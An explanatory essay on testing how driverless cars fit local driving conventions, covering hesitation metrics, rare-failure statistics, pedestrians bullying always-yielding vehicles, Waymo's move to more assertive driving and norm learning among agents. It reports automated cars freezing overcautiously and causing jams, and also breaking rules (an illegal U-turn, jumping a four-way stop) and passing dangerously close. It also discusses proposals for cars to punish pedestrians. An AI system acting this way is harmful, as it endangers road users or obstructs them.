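
Hesitation is the time between the other party clearly giving way and the car starting to move. A false start is when the car starts, then stops again before it is through. The tester should record both, along with each time somebody waves the car on and whether it responds.

The test should also record how other people react. Useful signs of trouble are a driver braking harder than about 3 m/s², a driver swerving, and a pedestrian stepping back. The car's own sensors may capture some of these reactions, but they can miss the hardest braking if it happens two cars behind, so the track needs its own cameras.

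Although a crash count for the encounter with the family would be zero, these measures would show that the car ignored a wave, stopped for 11 seconds and started at the wrong moment, and that four people jumped back.

The results should also include how often the car needed remote help and how long other road users had to wait each time. Staff at a control centre can advise a robotaxi that is stuck, and in June Waymo made more remote assistance available when a car enters a freeway construction zone, according to its NHTSA filing. This is a sensible safeguard, but if a person told the car when to go, the encounter is evidence about that person's judgement rather than the software's.

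Some of these measures depend on judgement. For example, two people may disagree about when an oncoming driver has clearly given way. Two coders should therefore score the same film independently, and the tester should publish how far their agreement exceeds chance.

### Which drivers to compare with

A three-second hesitation may be normal at one junction and annoying at another, so the car is best compared with local drivers who go through the same staged encounters without knowing what is being tested. Comparing those drivers with film of ordinary traffic where the car will operate can show whether the staging changed how they behaved.

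Tests of safety and social fit should compare the agent with different groups of drivers. For hesitation and false starts, the comparison should be with ordinary drivers, because people's expectations come from the traffic they usually meet. For gaps, speed and hard braking, a careful driver is the better standard. If half the drivers at a crossing cut in front of pedestrians, a car that does the same will seem normal, but it should still fail the safety test.

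There may be no baseline yet for how people behave in rare events. Hogan is confident that no other driver would have tried to pass the police on Interstate 280. That is probably true of nearly everyone, but film from patrol cars could show whether one driver in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand tries to pass. Drivers from other states who have never encountered a traffic break would be an especially useful comparison. They have the same gap in experience as the software, so their behavior could show how much an agent should be able to work out from flashing lights and a car in the way.

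### How a good average hides rare failures

Suppose local drivers take 1.5 seconds on average to move once another driver gives way. An automated car takes 1 second in 97% of encounters and 11 seconds in the remaining 3%. Its average of 1.3 seconds is better than the human average, but it gets stuck in about one encounter in 33. The tester should therefore report the slowest cases as well as the average, separately for each type of encounter. Otherwise, thousands of easy junctions would hide the results from a few traffic breaks.

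Small tests can miss such failures. If a car fails 1% of the time when a van hides the officer, 30 staged runs will show no failure about 74% of the time. A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, and that conclusion applies only to the variations tested.

Even a 1% failure rate can cause regular failures when a whole fleet shares it. Rivers puts Waymo's recalled fleet at 4,488 cars. If each made 20 trips a day, and one trip in 10,000 involved an officer directing traffic, the fleet would meet about nine such officers a day and, failing 1% of the time, would fail about once every 11 days. At the same rate of encounters, a person who makes four trips a day would meet one officer in nearly seven years.

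Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Route 101, whereas human drivers would have made their mistakes more independently. Each entry exposed the workers to another car, so all three count when measuring danger, but they count more like one when counting the kinds of situation the software gets wrong.

Fixing a reported failure may leave similar ones in place, as the closed-lane and school-bus violations after Waymo's updates suggest. A tester should keep some test encounters secret from the developers and run them after every update, along with those the car has already passed. Until the car passes, its operator can keep it out of places where the problem is likely, as Waymo did by leaving the freeways. Avoiding places works less well when an officer steps into a junction to direct traffic after a crash, because the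 operator can't know beforehand which junction to avoid.

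## Keeping up when people and places change the convention

An agent that passes every test with local drivers can later stop matching how they drive, because they also learn from it. A convention lasts only while people expect each other to follow it, and sharing a street with driverless cars can change those expectations. An agent trained on video recorded before it arrived has learned how people treat each other, but they may treat the agent differently.

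### A crossing where the car always yields

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to work out how pedestrians might respond to self-driving cars. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the argument, and each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
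| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

As at the narrowing, two outcomes are stable. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going.

Suppose stepping out is worth 1 to a pedestrian if the driver yields and −1,000 if the driver doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. If a driver fails to yield with probability q, stepping out is worth (1 − q) − 1,000q, which is better than waiting only if q is below about 0.1%. If one driver in 100 is too distracted or drunk to yield, the pedestrian should wait. If the car is certain to yield, stepping out is better.

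In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross at will and cars barely move. Drivers of other cars could also cut in front of an automated car, knowing that it will brake.

The prediction assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people who can't tell may keep waiting. Given the payoffs above, if one human driver in 100 fails to yield, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should keep waiting until about 90% of them are automated. Robotaxis with roof sensors are easy to recognise, so pedestrians could start stepping out in front of them much sooner.

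### The game played step by step

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) spreads the encounter over several turns. Two road users approach the same point along a grid, and on each turn they simultaneously choose whether to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but if neither gives way they crash. The solution works backwards from the crossing point, because the value of each position depends on the positions they could reach next.

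The best strategy is usually to choose at random with particular probabilities, since a predictable player is easy to exploit. Suppose that two players start level, each moves fast at random half the time, and the first difference between them settles who goes first. After five turns, they will still be level in one encounter in 32, and may then crash.

Fox and colleagues found that optimal play always includes some chance of a collision. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) conclude from this that a car that yields every time will make little or no progress, because other people learn that they can always go first.

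The players risk colliding when they can signal only through their positions and share no rule about who goes first. If both followed a rule such as priority for whoever comes from the right, they could avoid the risk even when they started level. But such a rule wouldn't help a car that always brakes unless pedestrians waited because they thought it rude to push in.

### Replacing the risk of a collision

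One way to restore the balance is to make stepping out in front of the car slightly unpleasant. Camara and colleagues suggest horns or even jets of water. The milder the penalty, the more often the car must use it. If being honked at has a payoff of −2 for the pedestrian in the table, the car must honk at more than half of those who step out.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, propose that a car could instead come uncomfortably close to people who push in. They point out that it is unclear whether deliberately causing the public even small harms is legal. Driving that close would also reduce the safety margin. A car moving at 5 m/s covers the last metre in a fifth of a second, and it may have mistaken someone who stumbled into the road for someone pushing in.

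Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, but also suggests that planners could welcome the change and give more streets to pedestrians. Stricter enforcement would go against a recent trend. Virginia decriminalised jaywalking in 2020, Denver and California in 2023, and New York City in 2024, according to *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a commentary from Changing Lanes. The commentary suggests relying on social disapproval, which helped to end smoking in restaurants. That would take longer than installing a horn, but it wouldn't involve using cars to punish people.

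People's caution may also protect the cars, because a pedestrian who is nearly certain that a robotaxi will stop may still not want to test it. When Camara and Fox had pairs of people walk towards a crossing point in a laboratory, the participants behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing three seconds. In virtual reality with a car, participants behaved as if almost no saving of time could justify a collision.

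Experiments have given mixed results on whether people cross more readily in front of automated cars. *Wait or cross?* lists two from Delft. One, with 24 participants and a hidden driver, found no significant difference in the gaps people needed to cross. The other, a simulation with 60 participants, found that people were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles, especially if they trusted the vehicles or often broke traffic rules.

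### Evidence from the road

Automated minibuses ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Camara and colleagues report that once local people learned that the buses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun, making passengers on their way to work wait.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes an experiment with a real vehicle. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations and the vehicle in 43%. The vehicle hit nobody, but the operator made three emergency stops. Participants said they would have been less aggressive without an operator there, so the experiment probably overstates how aggressive people would be toward an empty car.

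In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes in front of either the Waymo or another human driver nearby.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
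| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car changing lanes | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers left the Waymo a gap about 2 metres shorter. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the car's tendency to yield, or may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and needs less room.

The last row of the table suggests another explanation. A driver who pulls in while travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind is moving away from it by almost 2 metres every second, and so needs a smaller gap. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared only cases with the car behind travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, but that comparison doesn't allow for the difference in speed between the two cars. Gaps below 5 metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo, which doesn't suggest widespread bullying.

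People evidently take some advantage of cautious vehicles, but robotaxis still get around. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025. One reason may be that they don't always yield, which would give pedestrians who had seen this good reason to wait. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a journalist who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

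An agent's designer should keep separate records of how people treat the agent and how they treat each other, and give recent encounters more weight. Suppose drivers cut in front of a car in 10% of its first 10,000 encounters, then in 30% of the next 1,000. The average over all 11,000 would still be below 12%, but the average over the latest 200 would be close to 30%.

### Making cars more assertive

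Waymo changed how its cars drive because they were too cautious. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars used to wait at stop signs for anyone who arrived at the same time. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

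Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Ludwick justifies this by saying that road rules can conflict, since drivers should neither cross the line nor obstruct traffic. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now finds they manage as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other cars.

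People outside the cars had complaints. A man in a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Bindley describes another that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. At the time, California police couldn't issue a citation to a car without a driver, although the law was about to change.

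These incidents don't all have the same cause. Passing a parked truck and setting off promptly are plausible results of a more assertive policy. The U-turn may have been a failure to detect or obey a sign, and Waymo didn't comment on it.

Making Waymo's cars more assertive hasn't ended complaints that they are too cautious. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (May 2026) described cars that froze or overreacted at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams. A month later, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A car can be too assertive at a crosswalk and too cautious beside a plastic bag, so adjusting one setting can't fix both problems. Waymo's 2026 software updates dealt partly with other problems, such as construction zones and officers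 directing traffic.

The crash figures show no obvious harm from the change. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in December 2025 and 95% fewer about a year later. But both figures cover all the miles its cars had driven, including those before the change. To measure the effect of assertiveness, Waymo would have to compare the old and new software on the same streets, counting delays, hard braking by other drivers and pedestrians who step back.

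### Moving to another place

People also have to learn local conventions. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through the traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. A self-driving car trained on the residents might misread the tourists, and one trained elsewhere might misread both.

There is less direct evidence that driving policies fail for this reason. The policy trained in Boston reached its destination in only 42% of simulated Singapore scenes before further practice, but that test mainly involved driving on the other side of the road. Pedestrians and drivers behaved differently in Leeds, Athens and Munich, so a policy trained in one city could misread people in another, but those differences don't show how often it would. No published road trial appears to have moved one policy between cities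 and counted how often it misread people.

Crash rates don't show how well Waymo's cars handle local conventions. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. Their rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Local conventions could explain part of this variation, but so could denser streets or differences between the human drivers in each city. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that cars in the company's 15 US cities keep meeting situations they have no script for, a category that includes floods and roadworks as well as conventions.

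A designer can adapt a policy with local data. Suppose a car moves from a city where the nearer driver goes first in 90% of encounters to one where the figure is 30%, and its designer gives the old figure the weight of 20 encounters. If the encounters in the new city match the 30% figure, the car's estimate falls to 70% after 10 of them, 50% after 40 and 36% after 180. Giving the old city less weight would speed this up, but a few unusual encounters could then skew the estimate.

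**Adjustable parameters**, such as the following distance or how sure the car must be before it goes, need less data. Changing them can make a car bolder or more cautious, but it can't account for drivers in the new city using direction of travel instead of distance.

**Prompting** can give such a rule directly to a language model that helps plan the driving. In *NormGym*'s simulated communities, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided violations about twice as often when the researchers told it the hidden rule. But somebody still has to find out the rule and notice when it changes.

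### Learning from horns and complaints

An agent can learn from a horn or a complaint that it has broken a local norm. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) suggest that a shared database of such reactions could help cars adapt to driving customs in different cities. They tested the idea in simulated games without people.

In one game, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents can punish each other with a beam, and everyone receives a record of who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether they punished.

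Each agent trains a classifier to predict from this record what the group punishes. The classifier gives each case i a probability of punishment pᵢ, and training minimises

−(1/P) Σ log pᵢ − (1/P′) Σ log(1 − pᵢ),

where the first sum covers P punished cases and the second covers P′ unpunished ones. An agent earns a small extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier expects the group to punish, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else. This makes punishment more consistent, so other agents can learn what to avoid.

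Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one colour and collected more reward, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early, accidental patterns of punishment had grown into a norm that was bad for everyone.

On a road, the same process could teach a car to speed. Suppose half the cars keep to the limit and half speed, and drivers honk at 4% of the cars that keep to the limit and 1% of those that speed. Keeping to the limit accounts for 80% of the punished cases and 49% of the unpunished ones. The formula gives the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, so the classifier would put the probability of punishment for keeping to the limit at 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.49), or 62%. It would label keeping to the limit as disapproved, even though drivers didn't honk at 96% of the cars that did so.

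Pedestrians can't honk at the speeding cars that endanger them, and a car travelling at 40 mph needs 78% more braking distance than one at 30 mph. A designer should therefore rule out speeding and other dangerous behaviour before the agent learns from sanctions such as honking, and collect complaints from pedestrians as well as drivers.

Silence is also weak evidence of approval. Vinitsky and colleagues count every unused opportunity to punish as approval, but a driver who doesn't honk may just be patient. Honking is ambiguous too, as in Chennai, so a self-driving car shouldn't count every honk as a reprimand.

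Another difficulty is that the classifiers worked best when the researchers stopped training them partway through. In a second game, when training continued, the group's reward rose early and then fell. This may be because once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as wrong. An agent that has to follow changing customs can't stop learning for good, so it would need to keep old examples and occasionally check whether people still object to the behavior in them.

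### When agents form their own conventions

As agents become more common, they will meet each other more often. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models would develop conventions without anyone choosing one for them.

In most runs, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if both picked the same letter and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five encounters in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, groups agreed on one letter by round 15. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

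The groups chose some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3% of the time by the third. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As agents learned from each other's choices, this asymmetry grew into a group-wide preference, which testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed.

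The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

These groups contained no people, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and only points depended on the letters. The thresholds therefore can't predict how many robotaxis it would take to change a city's driving.

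The results suggest that developers should test agents in groups as well as individually. But agents that behave alike haven't necessarily formed a convention. Bindley describes two Waymo cars changing lanes at the same moment in a San Francisco tunnel, which could have happened just because both ran the same software in the same traffic.

A fleet could also mistake its own habits for a local convention. Suppose 60% of the encounters a car observes at a narrowing are between cars of its own fleet, which let the farther car go first. In the other 40%, people let the nearer car go first nine times out of ten. Across all encounters, the nearer car goes first only 36% of the time, so a car that learned from all of them would adopt the opposite of what people do. To learn how to treat people, it should use only encounters that involve them.
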